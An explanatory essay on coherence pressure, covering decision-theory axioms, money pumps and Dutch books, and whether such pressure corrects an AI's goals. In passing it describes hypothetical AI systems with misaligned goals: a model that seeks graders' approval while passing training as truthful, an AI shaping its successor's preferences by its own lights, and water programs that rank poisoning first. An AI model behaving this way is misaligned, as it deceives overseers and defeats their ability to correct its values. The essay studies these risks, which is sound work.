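# Coherence pressure: how far the exploitation of inconsistent preferences corrects an agent's values

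## What does it mean for the world to correct a belief or a preference?

Coherence pressure is any incentive or selection effect that makes an agent's preferences more consistent because inconsistency leaves the agent worse off. An agent here is anything that chooses between options, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. The idea grew out of decision theory, the study of how choices, beliefs and desires fit together. Writers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence took it up because, if machines become much more capable than people, a great deal will depend on what those machines aim at. It would be convenient if the experience that makes them capable also corrected their aims. Many of these writers think it will not, but coherence pressure is one reason to think it might, to some extent.

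Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) put the pessimistic view in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence will be lethal. Item 21 contrasts what a system believes with what it wants. Questions of fact, such as what the environment is like or which actions have which effects, have something like a single answer, and reality "hits back" at a learner that gets it wrong, because its predictions fail. Yudkowsky sees no single answer for the choice of a utility function (roughly, what the agent wants; the exact meaning comes below), only many "reflectively coherent fixpoints". Each is a set of wants that an agent would keep after thinking it through, because it finds no conflict among them and those wants give it no reason to change them. An agent that wants to cure malaria could be at such a point, and so could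 one that wants to turn the Earth into paperclips.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, expressed this idea with a spatial metaphor the same year, describing good capabilities as something like a well that draws systems in. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so a system under pressure to succeed at any of them tends to move towards general competence. But the well has a "free parameter", which is what the system uses its competence for, and Soares knows of no equally strong well that pulls this parameter towards the objective its makers intended.

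A weather forecast shows exactly how the world can correct a belief. Suppose a program gives a 0.2 probability of rain for tomorrow, and it rains. A common way to measure the error is to square the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1, which gives (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. The slope of this error at 0.2 is 2 × (0.2 − 1) = −1.6. It is negative, so a slightly higher forecast would have had a smaller error. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, moves a system's adjustable numbers a small step against the slope. With a step size of 0.1, the forecast for days like this one goes from 0.2 to 0.36.

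One wet day is weak evidence, and a dry day would lower the forecast again. But if it rains on 70 per cent of such days, the upward and downward adjustments balance only at 0.7, and a program that started at 0.95 would drift down to the same forecast. Nobody has to know that figure in advance, because it comes from the weather. The correction also tends to spread. If the program went wrong because it misread air pressure, fixing that error will also improve its wind forecasts.

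Evidence that corrects an agent's beliefs can leave its preferences uncorrected. Suppose a rescue service and a burglar both use a rain forecast, the burglar because he wants to know when the streets will be empty. Seeing when it actually rains corrects the beliefs of both and makes both better at what they do, but the rainfall record doesn't show any error in what the burglar wants.

When someone orders oysters, dislikes them and never orders them again, the experience has mostly corrected a belief about how oysters taste rather than a preference. The person still wants a pleasant meal, which is why they stop ordering oysters. Some tastes do change with exposure in a way that this account doesn't capture, but nothing about the change shows that the later taste is more accurate.

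Other people's disapproval is a better candidate for correcting preferences. The burglar may go to prison, and a company that trains an AI system can score its behaviour and adjust it accordingly. In training, a bad score changes the system in the same way whether the fault lay in a belief or in a goal, so it is an overstatement to say that nothing ever corrects bad preferences. Yudkowsky's narrower claim is about a system whose goal fits the scoring rule on the cases that come up in training but departs from it elsewhere. Suppose one model wants to tell the truth and another wants its graders' approval. They give the same answers to every question the graders can check and earn the same scores, so training cannot separate them. A false belief that survived training would still be exposed later, when a prediction failed, but a misplaced wish for approval would not, so the model would go on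 seeking approval.

Yudkowsky and Soares both rest much of their case on human evolution. Natural selection optimised human ancestors only for passing on their genes, and it did so through hunger, sexual desire and other drives that served this end at the time. When people later became able to reason about reproduction directly, they did not adopt it as their goal. They invented condoms, as Soares points out, and used the same general intelligence to reach the Moon. This is a single case and a debatable model for machine learning. Soares himself grants that human developers have a better chance than natural selection had, because they can foresee the problem and change their methods. Developers can also give finer feedback as a system improves, for instance by correcting one that has learned a crude rule against lying and missed the exceptions. All of this depends on somebody who can recognise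 the mistake and mark it, whereas rain corrects a forecast of dry weather without any such person.

One kind of fault in preferences, however, needs no outside judge. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap. She can end up with the drink she started with, three pennies poorer. Nobody has to persuade her that this is bad, because she would rather have kept the pennies. Decision theorists call such a series of trades a money pump. The equivalent with bets is a Dutch book, in which an agent accepts a set of wagers that together lose whatever happens. From such arguments, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes only that there is some non-zero pressure on advanced AI to become more coherent, provided that it is at least minimally goal-directed to begin with. It does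 not follow that such systems must be coherent. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, uses the word "force", which seems about right, since a force can be real but too weak to move anything.

Even here, the signal is less informative than the forecaster's error, which showed which way to adjust the forecast. The tea drinker's lost pennies show that her three preferences are inconsistent, but reversing any one of them would make them consistent, and each reversal would put a different drink at the top of her list.

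So the world does penalise some sets of preferences. How strong this pressure is depends on whether agents with conflicting preferences actually incur these losses, and whether they change as a result. A separate question is whether the change improves their values or only makes them more consistent. The pressure could easily be strong without improving values. If it made preferences more consistent regardless of their content, it might turn an agent that pursued a harmful goal fitfully into one that pursued it effectively.

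### Preference, utility and expected utility

The word "preference" can mean a disposition to choose one option over another, or the internal state that produces such choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines it as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent rates one thing above another. Most philosophers favour the internal reading, on which preferences explain choices but are distinct from them. The distinction often makes no difference, but it matters when an agent has no view about two options and has to pick one anyway, because an observer who looks only at choices will record a preference where the agent has none.

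A utility function assigns a number to each outcome such that the agent chooses as if it were maximising the probability-weighted average of those numbers. Economists once used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure. In the modern theory, the numbers are derived from the agent's preferences and only describe them, so an agent can have a utility function without feeling or calculating anything.

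The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses an example to show where utility numbers come from. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. That ranking doesn't show whether she likes Bangkok nearly as much as Cardiff or hardly more than Amsterdam. To find out, we offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery ticket that yields either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and we vary the odds until she doesn't mind which she gets. Suppose this happens when the chance of Cardiff is ¾. If we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, the ticket's expected utility is ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = 0.75. Bangkok's utility must also be 0.75, because she rates Bangkok and the ticket equally.

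That last sum is an expected utility. In general, if a lottery L gives outcome O₁ with probability p₁, O₂ with probability p₂ and so on, then

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

where u is the utility function. Now the traveller has to choose between Bangkok for certain and a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam. The toss has an expected utility of 0.5 against Bangkok's 0.75, so she takes Bangkok. If the organisers raise the chance of Cardiff to 90 per cent, the gamble is worth 0.9 and she takes the gamble.

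The scale is arbitrary. If we set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok comes out at 4, the coin toss at 3 and the better gamble at 4.6, and she makes the same choices. The numbers also don't show whether her taste in cities is good, since a traveller with exactly the opposite ranking could have an equally good utility function.

### The four axioms

Only some patterns of preferences fit a utility function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which ones do in the 1940s, and their result is usually stated with four conditions, or axioms. Preferences are coherent if they satisfy these axioms, regardless of what the agent prefers.

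Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A diner offered soup or salad usually meets this condition, but it is less obvious that people meet it on larger matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda, and who may have no common measure for comparing the two.

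An agent's preferences are transitive if, whenever it ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, it also ranks A at least as high as C. The tea drinker breaks this rule openly, but there are less obvious ways to break it. Suppose 1,000 cups of coffee stand in a row, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before. A person who prefers her coffee unsweetened cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them. If her preferences were transitive, she would like the last cup at least as much as the first, but she clearly prefers the first.

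Independence means that if an agent ranks B at least as high as A, it still does so when both are mixed with the same chance of some third outcome. Suppose you prefer apple pie to cheesecake, and a friend will bring dessert if she can come tonight. Then you should prefer "pie if she comes, fruit if she doesn't" to "cheesecake if she comes, fruit if she doesn't", since you get fruit either way if she doesn't come.

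People often violate independence, and the best-known example comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 removed from both options. No utility function fits both preferences together, but many people who hold them see nothing wrong with them on reflection. Decision theorists still disagree about whether they are irrational.

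Continuity means that if an agent ranks B between A and C, it considers some lottery between A and C exactly as good as B. This rules out outcomes so terrible that the agent would not accept even a tiny chance of them for a modest gain. Many people would say that they would accept no risk of death for ten dollars, but most of them would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of being killed.

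Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, as with the two scales for the traveller's cities. The theorem applies to any kind of outcome, including holidays, paperclips and the welfare of strangers.

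It also does not imply that an agent will lose anything by having preferences that a utility function cannot represent. It only distinguishes them from preferences that a utility function can represent. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers on AI risk for missing this for more than a decade. Yudkowsky had raised a related doubt at the start of *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), where he asked why an artificial intelligence should care about a formalism merely because academics like it. Any reason would have to come from the arguments about trades and bets, which make their own assumptions.

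## How does an agent with incoherent preferences lose by its own standards?

The tea drinker's money pump works with any three options. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 for each swap to something it prefers. It starts with C and 100 in cash. It pays a trader 1 to swap C for B, another 1 to swap B for A, and another 1 to swap A for C. The agent has C again but is 3 poorer, and because it still prefers B to C, the trader can repeat the cycle.

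The agent has lost by its own preferences, which rank C and 100 above C and 97. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson adds that money has no special role here, since it isn't irrational to give away money you don't want. To exploit a monk who doesn't care about money, a trader has to find something the monk would mind losing. The agent must also like each new item better by some margin, however small, because otherwise it could avoid the trap by never paying for anything.

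The best-known example comes from Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, who got the idea from Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. Mr. S. can be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. He prefers full to associate professor, and associate to assistant, because each step up in rank matters more to him than $500. But he prefers assistant to full professor, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank. The department head lets him have the associate professorship instead of the assistant one for $25, and then the full professorship for another $25. Since Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor than a full one, the department head can then charge him again to return to the position he started with.

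Each of these comparisons is sensible on its own, but Davidson and colleagues thought that the three together could not be. Whichever job Mr. S. takes, he prefers another, so there is no job he can rationally choose.

A simple rule can also produce a cycle. Someone comparing flats on rent, size and location might prefer whichever of two flats is better on at least two of the three. Suppose the first flat is best on rent and second on size, the second is best on location and second on rent, and the third is best on size and second on location. She then prefers the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. The mathematician Kenneth May gave an example of this kind in 1954.

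### An agent that sees the trades coming

Mr. S. loses money because he decides on each offer without considering the ones that will follow. If he knew what the department head was planning, he could presumably refuse the first swap and keep his $25. Gustafsson agrees that a convincing money pump has to work on someone who knows the whole plan in advance. A trader who profits by knowing more than his customer hasn't shown that anything is wrong with the customer's preferences.

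Decision theorists use backward induction to work out what a well-informed agent would do. The agent predicts its choice at the last offer, uses that prediction to decide about the offer before, and so on back to the present. Suppose the agent starts with C and 100, and trading stops as soon as it refuses an offer. At the third offer it would hold A and 98, and it would accept C and 97 because it prefers C to A. Accepting the second offer therefore leads to C and 97, while refusing it leaves the agent with B and 99. The agent prefers B to C, so it would refuse. The first offer then amounts to trading C for B at a price of 1, which the agent accepts, and it ends with something it prefers to what it started with. Foresight therefore defeats the simple pump, though the agent refuses the second swap rather than the first.

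In 2020, Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz published a money pump that also works on agents with foresight. Suppose Mr. S. already has the assistant professorship, and the department head explains the whole plan to him at the start. Mr. S. can pay $25 to be left alone. If he doesn't pay, the department head will offer him the full professorship in exchange for his present job, at no charge. If he declines, the department head will offer him the associate professorship instead, also at no charge.

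Mr. S. reasons backwards from the last offer, where he would take the associate professorship because he prefers it to the job he has. Knowing this, he would accept the full professorship when it came up, because he prefers that to being an associate. So if he doesn't pay now, he will end up as a full professor on $5,000. He would rather stay an assistant professor on $6,000, even at a cost of $25, so he pays. He could have kept both his job and the money by refusing all three offers, but he knows he wouldn't.

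Paying is reasonable for someone in Mr. S.'s position. Gustafsson accepts this and blames the preferences, since they are why Mr. S. cannot trust himself to keep refusing. If adding a penny to every option would leave an agent's preferences unchanged, a longer version of the scheme can make it pay more than $1,000,000 at the first step.

A trader can also get around foresight by repeating an offer if the agent refuses it, up to three offers in all. An agent that uses backward induction then accepts every offer and pays. But its reasoning relies on predictions about what it would do after making a mistake, and an agent that has just made a mistake might well doubt that its next choice will be sensible. The department head's scheme avoids this problem because the choice that backward induction recommends comes first and ends the dealing. Mr. S. only has to assume that he will choose sensibly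 at each point if he has chosen sensibly until then.

Agents with foresight can still lose, and in one strange case even perfectly coherent agents seem to. A trader offers larger and larger sums in an endless series, but an agent that accepts every offer has to return all the money and pay a fee. Accepting each offer looks better than stopping. *Money-Pump Arguments* answers that an agent with foresight can't be required to accept them all, because it would then expect to lose and would refuse at the start. Such an agent does have to pass up a sure gain, because wherever it stops, it would have done better to stop later. But it doesn't have to pay for something it could have kept, and no real trader can make infinitely many offers.

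### An agent that sticks to a plan

A simpler way out for Mr. S. is to decide at the beginning to refuse everything and then do so. Philosophers call this resolute choice. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of it and rejects them all as replies to the money-pump argument.

Mr. S. might keep his plan while still preferring to break it. When the department head offers him the associate professorship, he would turn down a job he likes better because he had planned to. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because the preference is supposed to reflect everything Mr. S. cares about, including any value he places on keeping his word. The $25 that the plan saved him doesn't justify turning the job down. By the last offer, paying the $25 is no longer one of his options, and his only alternative to following the plan is to take the job he prefers.

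Adopting the plan might instead change his preferences, so that he wants to remain an assistant professor more than he wants any other option on offer. He is then safe from exploitation, but his preferences are no longer cyclic. Gustafsson counts this as a success for the argument, because Mr. S. escaped by giving up the preferences it was meant to criticise.

He might also make himself unable to accept, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast. The original story didn't include that option, and if it costs more than the department head's fee, Mr. S. will pay the fee.

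The most interesting version holds that Mr. S. cares about how he gets a job as well as which job he gets. Being an assistant professor who paid a bribe for nothing is then a different outcome from being one who had to pay, and he may prefer almost anything to the former. Sometimes it is right to describe outcomes this finely. In the economist Mark Machina's example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. When the coin favours Abigail, she prefers to give Abigail the treat, although she was indifferent before the toss. She isn't inconsistent, because Abigail's getting the treat after a fair toss is different from Abigail's getting it as a favour. But if every difference in history could count in this way, any series of choices would be consistent under some description. Gustafsson therefore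 treats two outcomes as different only when it is rational to care about the difference. He thinks a lost chance to keep one's money is a sunk cost, which it is not rational to care about for its own sake.

This last step seems weaker than the rest of his case. Many people hate being taken for fools, and it isn't clear why their wish to avoid it should be less legitimate than the mother's wish to be fair.

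Whether there is any coherence pressure on an agent, however, depends on whether it actually loses something, so it hardly matters here who is right about rationality. A program that always carries out its plans would keep its $25, even if it had no good reason to carry them out. The philosopher Arif Ahmed has made a similar point about a related policy, which is to avoid any step that could lead to an outcome you would have rejected in a direct choice among all the final outcomes. He says that people with cyclic preferences who follow this policy avoid exploitation, even if they are irrational to follow it. Gustafsson rightly dismisses this as irrelevant to his own question, which is whether cyclic preferences are irrational. He also constructs a more elaborate pump, with chance events between the offers, in which every available step violates Ahmed's policy, so the policy gives no protection.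 Even so, an agent that keeps meeting such traders could get better at dealing with them and leave its preferences as they were.

### A Dutch book, and what the weather adds

The idea that inconsistency leads to a certain loss is older than Mr. S. It goes back to *Truth and probability* (Ramsey, 1931), an essay written in 1926, which applied it to beliefs. Frank Ramsey proposed measuring how strongly someone believes something by the bets she will accept on it. If her degrees of belief break the laws of probability, someone can make a "book" against her, now called a Dutch book, which is a set of bets she will accept that together lose her money whatever happens.

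Suppose she gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and also 0.6 to no rain. A ticket that pays 1 if it rains is worth 0.60 to her, because 0.6 × 1 = 0.60, and so is a ticket that pays 1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker sells her both. She has spent 1.20, and exactly one of the tickets will pay, so her result is

1 − (0.60 + 0.60) = −0.20

in either kind of weather. If she had given 0.4 to each, the bookmaker would have bought the tickets from her instead. She would have received 0.80 and had to pay out 1, which is again a loss of 0.20. She is safe from both schemes only if her two probabilities add up to 1.

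A forecaster whose beliefs are coherent but wrong can also lose money. In a place where it rains on 70 per cent of such days, he might give 0.95 to rain and 0.05 to no rain. At those prices, a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't cost him exactly 1 together and pay exactly 1, so no bookmaker can be sure of taking his money. But if he buys a rain ticket at 0.95 on each of 100 such days, he spends 95 and gets back about 70. He could also discover his error without betting, since about 30 of the days will be dry and he expected 5.

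Beliefs are therefore corrected by the weather when they don't fit the facts, as well as by a Dutch book when they don't fit together. The Dutch book doesn't determine which coherent beliefs an agent should adopt. The woman with 0.6 and 0.6 can become coherent by moving to 0.6 and 0.4, to 0.4 and 0.6, or to any other pair that adds up to 1. If it rains on 70 per cent of such days, some of these changes would take her further from the truth about rain. Once she starts keeping a record of the weather, it will move her towards 0.7 and 0.3. Ramsey drew a similar line when he separated a "lesser logic" of consistency from a larger logic concerned with discovering what is true.

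Only exploitation corrects preferences in this way. Mr. S. can't tell from his bribes which comparison to reverse, just as the tea drinker couldn't tell from her lost pennies, and nothing that happens later will correct his preferences as the weather can correct a forecast.

From the agent's own point of view, some ways of removing the cycle may be worse than keeping it. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, imagines an AI system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and that is training a successor. To be safe from the pump, the successor must lack one of these preferences. Suppose it prefers A to C instead. It will then be willing to pay to swap C for A, and the original system, which prefers C to A, will regard that as paying to make things worse. If the original system cares about what happens and not about whose choice brings it about, it therefore has some reason to keep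 the cycle in its successor.

### Pumps for gambles

An agent can have orderly preferences among jobs and flats and still lose money because of how it treats risk. Gustafsson describes someone who prefers $1 million for certain to a coin toss for $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. Yet she prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because she may get nothing either way. Adding a one-in-three chance of nothing to each of the first two options produces the second two, so if she satisfied the independence axiom, she would choose the million-dollar option both times. Maurice Allais's gambles involve the same attraction to certainty.

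Now suppose she owns a ticket with a one-in-three chance of $3 million. She has a two-in-three chance of getting through a first draw, and if she does, a coin toss decides whether she wins. A trader tells her that if she gets through the draw, he will offer her $1 million in place of the toss, unless she pays him $10 now to leave her alone. She knows that she would accept the offer, because she prefers the certain million to the toss. Not paying would therefore give her a two-in-three chance of $1 million, and she prefers the ticket she already has, so she pays. However the draw and the toss turn out, she has $10 less than if she had refused to pay and then refused the million.

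She pays to protect herself against her own later choice. While planning, she wants to keep the coin toss, but once she gets through the draw, she would want to swap it for the million. If her preferences satisfied independence, she would rank the toss and the million in the same order before and after the draw, and would not need the protection.

The pump works on an agent whose preference reverses in this way. Someone who prefers the million to the coin toss but is indifferent between the two longer shots also violates independence, but the trader's scheme as it stands doesn't exploit her. *Money-Pump Arguments* needs further assumptions to cover her case, including transitivity and completeness, and philosophers dispute whether any pump establishes completeness.

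Nobody has found a money pump for violations of continuity. An agent violates this axiom if, for example, it refuses any risk of sudden death, however tiny, for the sake of a second chocolate bar. The closest anyone has come is a case in which such an agent pays a fixed price to avoid smaller and smaller risks. In Bales's version, the agent pays a penny to remove a 10 per cent risk of some dreaded outcome, and would pay the same to remove a risk of 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent or 0.01 per cent. At a risk of one in a billion, this works out at £10 million for each disaster avoided, and the figure rises without limit as the risk shrinks.

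The payment may be foolish, but it removes some chance of the dreaded outcome, which would have left the agent far worse off by its own preferences. The trader therefore cannot guarantee that the agent will regret the deal. Gustafsson calls the argument "almost" a money pump and concedes that forbidding this kind of payment may be less plausible than forbidding payment for what you could have kept. He also mentions a rule that ranks gambles by their chance of the worst outcome, using the chance of the next worst only to break ties. An agent that follows this rule can satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, and no series of trades will bring it a certain loss, but no ordinary utility function represents its preferences.

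Bales doubts that even very capable AI systems would give up such preferences. A system that counts suffering in proportion to the number of people who suffer might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and pay a fixed amount to avoid any chance of it. Such a system wouldn't necessarily be easy to cheat. If a stranger promised it an infinite benefit for £100, it would have to consider whether he was lying, and whether the £100 could do more for the same end elsewhere. So the wish to avoid sure losses cannot by itself turn an agent into an expected utility maximiser, even if the money pumps for the other three axioms succeed.

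### What the trader needs

The department head can exploit Mr. S. only because he knows what Mr. S. prefers, he has all three jobs to give away, and Mr. S. believes him when he says what he will offer next. These conditions are hard to meet outside such stories. Bales points out that a trader with no access to some rare mineral can't exploit a flaw in an AI system's preferences about it. Other agents must know about the flaw, want to take advantage of it and be able to.

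The trader also needs to make several offers, in the right order. Someone who chooses once between a full and an associate professorship reveals no cycle and loses nothing by having one. The preferences must also stay the same between offers. Davidson and colleagues noticed that three choices made at different times could each come from a rational ranking if the chooser had changed his mind in between. They therefore thought it better to treat a preference as a lasting disposition and single choices as evidence for it.

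The simple pump also requires the agent to learn nothing. Mr. S. may well become suspicious after one trip round the circle, in which case the department head makes only $75. This doesn't trouble Gustafsson. He says that people who revise their preferences to stop the losses have learned the lesson of the argument, and that he would be more worried if otherwise rational people let a trader keep taking their money. How people actually behave when they meet such offers is an empirical question.

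The rarity of such schemes doesn't trouble him. He assumes that if preferences would force an agent into irrational behaviour in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, because whether you are rational shouldn't depend on luck. That is reasonable as a claim about rationality, but the pressure on an agent does depend on luck. Suppose an agent with a preference cycle would lose 3 if it met a suitable trader, and the chance of meeting one in a given year is one in a million. The expected loss is 0.000003 a year, and almost any effort to remove the cycle would outweigh that.

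An agent can go round a cycle without a trader. The woman with the three flats could move into each one as it fell vacant, pay for a van each time, and be back where she started after three moves. Bales accepts that ordinary events can lead an agent round a cycle like this, but he thinks they justify only limited protection against such cycles. Coherent preferences also give little protection against a determined adversary, since real exploiters seldom rely on cycles. They lie, threaten, or know more about the stock market than their victims do, and they can do all of this to an agent whose preferences satisfy every axiom.

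## Which goals does a test of coherence let through?

Even if money pumps and Dutch books were so common that only agents with coherent preferences survived, we would know very little about what the survivors wanted. This is because the axioms of coherent preference, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states them, put no limit on what the options may be.

Imagine a program that looks after a town's water supply. It can make the water cleaner, leave it as it is or poison it. Call these outcomes G, N and H, for good, neutral and harmful. The program gives G a utility of 1, N a utility of 0.6 and H a utility of 0. Given a choice between N for certain and a coin toss between G and H, it chooses N, because the toss has an expected utility of 0.5.

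If we swap the utilities of G and H, so that H has 1 and G has 0, we get a new program that also prefers N to the coin toss, for the same reason. In general, it prefers one gamble to another exactly when the old program would have done so with G and H exchanged. If the new program violated an axiom, the old one would violate it too, and the old one doesn't. So the new program is just as coherent, and it ranks poisoning the town above everything else. It is also just as safe from money pumps, since the swap doesn't create any cycles for a trader to exploit.

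The town would treat the two programs differently and would switch off the second if it could, because people object to being poisoned. They would object just as much if the program's preferences were inconsistent.

Decision theorists don't see this as a defect in the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes decision theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside the question of what it is appropriate to desire. Some philosophers think that rationality requires more than consistency and that harmful goals might be irrational on other grounds, but the axioms don't exclude those goals.

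### Counting the rankings

We can count how many sets of preferences a test of coherence removes. With three options there are three pairs, and an agent can prefer either member of each, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns of strict preference. Six are consistent rankings, and the other two are cycles that run in opposite directions. With ten options there are 45 pairs and 2⁴⁵ patterns, or about 3.5 × 10¹³. Only 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 are consistent rankings, so the test removes all but about one pattern in ten million.

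Each of the ten options comes first in 362,880 of the rankings that pass the test, or a tenth of them. If one of the options is harmful, it comes first in as many of these rankings as any other option.

The test raises the share of agents whose clear favourite is the harmful option from about 0.2 per cent to 10 per cent. To be the clear favourite, an option has to win all nine of its comparisons, and a given option does so in only one pattern in 512. In about 98 per cent of patterns, no option beats all the others. The test removes these patterns, so every agent that passes has a clear favourite. The share for each good option rises by the same amount.

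This count is only an illustration, because it treats all patterns as equally likely, and no real agent gets its preferences that way. Suppose training had made rankings with a helpful option first nine times as common as all other rankings together. Nine in ten of the agents that passed would then put a helpful option first, but because of the training. The test could favour good goals if harmful preferences tended to be more incoherent than good ones, or harmful goals if the reverse were true, but the axioms don't imply either.

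### Repairing a cycle

Coherence pressure may also work by changing agents instead of removing them. Suppose a company builds many water programs, and training makes them lean toward the right ranking, G over N over H. For each pair of outcomes, a program's preference agrees with that ranking with a probability of 0.8, independently of the other pairs. This figure is invented, and the example shows only how a repair can work.

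G comes first if the program prefers it to both N and H, which happens in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of programs. N comes first in 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 per cent and H in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent. The remaining 16 per cent have cyclic preferences.

Most of these cycles run the same way. The program prefers cleaning the water (G) to leaving it alone (N), and leaving it alone to poisoning it (H), but prefers poisoning it to cleaning it. We can see at once that the last preference is the bad one, and reversing it gives the ranking G, N, H. But consistency alone can't determine which preference to reverse, just as it couldn't for the tea drinker. Reversing the preference for G over N gives N, H, G, and reversing the one for N over H gives H, G, N, which are also consistent rankings.

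If each program with a cycle reverses one link at random, a third of these programs end up ranking G first, a third N and a third H. Across all programs, G then comes first in 69.3 per cent, N in 21.3 per cent and H in 9.3 per cent. Every program now has a consistent ranking, but the share that ranks poisoning the water (H) first has more than doubled.

The result depends heavily on the preferences the programs start with. If training had given them an equally strong leaning towards the ranking H over N over G, the figures for G and H would be swapped. If it had given them no leaning, each outcome would rank first in a third of cases.

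The outcome also depends on how strongly the programs hold their preferences. A sensible program would presumably give up its weakest preference in the cycle, rather than one chosen at random. If the weakest is always one that disagrees with the ranking G over N over H, the repairs add nothing to H's share. If the weakest is always one that agrees with that ranking, the repairs add more to H's share than random repairs would. When two preferences in a cycle fit the case being considered, the program gives up one of them at random. The table gives the results for these cases and for a company that scraps every program with a cycle.

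| Treatment of the programs with cycles | G first | N first | H first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (16% have no first choice) | 64% | 16% | 4% |
| Reverse a random link | 69.3% | 21.3% | 9.3% |
| Reverse a link that disagrees with G over N over H | 78.4% | 17.6% | 4% |
| Reverse a link that agrees with G over N over H | 64% | 22.4% | 13.6% |
| Scrap the program | 76.2% | 19.0% | 4.8% |

So information about the strength of preferences can help a great deal, but only if training has made the program hold its good preferences more strongly than its bad ones.

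With more than three options, the rest of an agent's preferences can also help identify the one that doesn't fit. Suppose a program can poison the water, cut it off, ignore a leak or clean the water, and it prefers them in that order in every comparison except one: it prefers cleaning the water to poisoning it. The other five preferences are consistent with each other, and reversing the sixth is the only single change that removes every cycle. A program that wanted to change as little as possible would therefore reverse it, and lose its only decent preference.

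An agent may not see its losses as a reason to fix its preferences. AI Impacts notes that an agent that loses money through a series of trades could conclude that losing money is good, since it considered each trade good. The pressure can change such an agent without outside help only if the agent notices the inconsistency, thinks the likely losses are worth attention, takes them as a reason to become coherent, and can alter its own preferences.

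### Can any behaviour fail the test?

So far, we have been able to look up what each program prefers. An observer usually sees only what an agent does, and in 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. His construction is very simple. Let h be everything that has happened so far, including the agent's own actions, and let a be its next action. Then define

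U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 at every step for whatever it does, and would have scored less for doing anything else. The tea drinker who pays three pennies to get back to her original drink is a perfect maximiser by this measure, because each swap scores 1 and refusing it would have scored less.

Shah's best-known example is a robot that just twitches, perhaps because someone has connected its motors to a random number generator. It counts as a maximiser of expected utility because we can give it a utility function on which whatever it does has the highest utility, even breaking down when it does. A robot trying to twitch as much as possible might have a reason to protect its power supply, but this one isn't trying to do that. It is hard to see it as having any preferences, and so hard to see how anyone could exploit it.

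Shah was responding to an argument about AI risk. According to this argument, people won't be able to spot inconsistencies in a system much more intelligent than they are, because the system would have spotted them too. It will therefore look to them like a maximiser of expected utility, and such maximisers are dangerous. But the twitching robot is also a maximiser and is harmless, so any danger must come from something more, such as pursuing a goal in the ordinary sense. Shah thought that people probably would build systems that pursue goals, but he denied that the mathematics shows this.

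He later supported the point by imagining a world without chance, where an AI system can predict everything. Most of the axioms concern gambles and would hardly matter there, which leaves little more than transitivity. It seems that advanced AI would still be dangerous in such a world, so it is strange to suppose that the danger comes from its preferences being transitive.

Philosophers had already met a similar problem. John Broome discussed a man called Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to Rome. This looks like a cycle. But Maurice may think that staying at home is cowardly when he could have gone mountaineering, and perfectly all right when he could have gone to Rome. If these count as different outcomes, he has a consistent ranking of four options:

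1. staying at home instead of going to Rome
2. going to Rome
3. going mountaineering
4. staying at home instead of going mountaineering

The cycle has disappeared, and Maurice makes the same choices as before.

Gustafsson faced this same difficulty with Mr. S., and Broome proposed much the same remedy, which is to count outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one of them. But such a rule already depends on a judgement about what it is rational to care about. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome therefore used the problem to argue against the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable.

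*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) defends a moderate form of that view. It argues that standard decision theory already assumes that the description of a choice captures everything relevant. On this account, if cowardice matters to Maurice, a list of options that leaves it out is a bad description of his choice. We can correct the list without deciding whether cowardice ought to matter to him.

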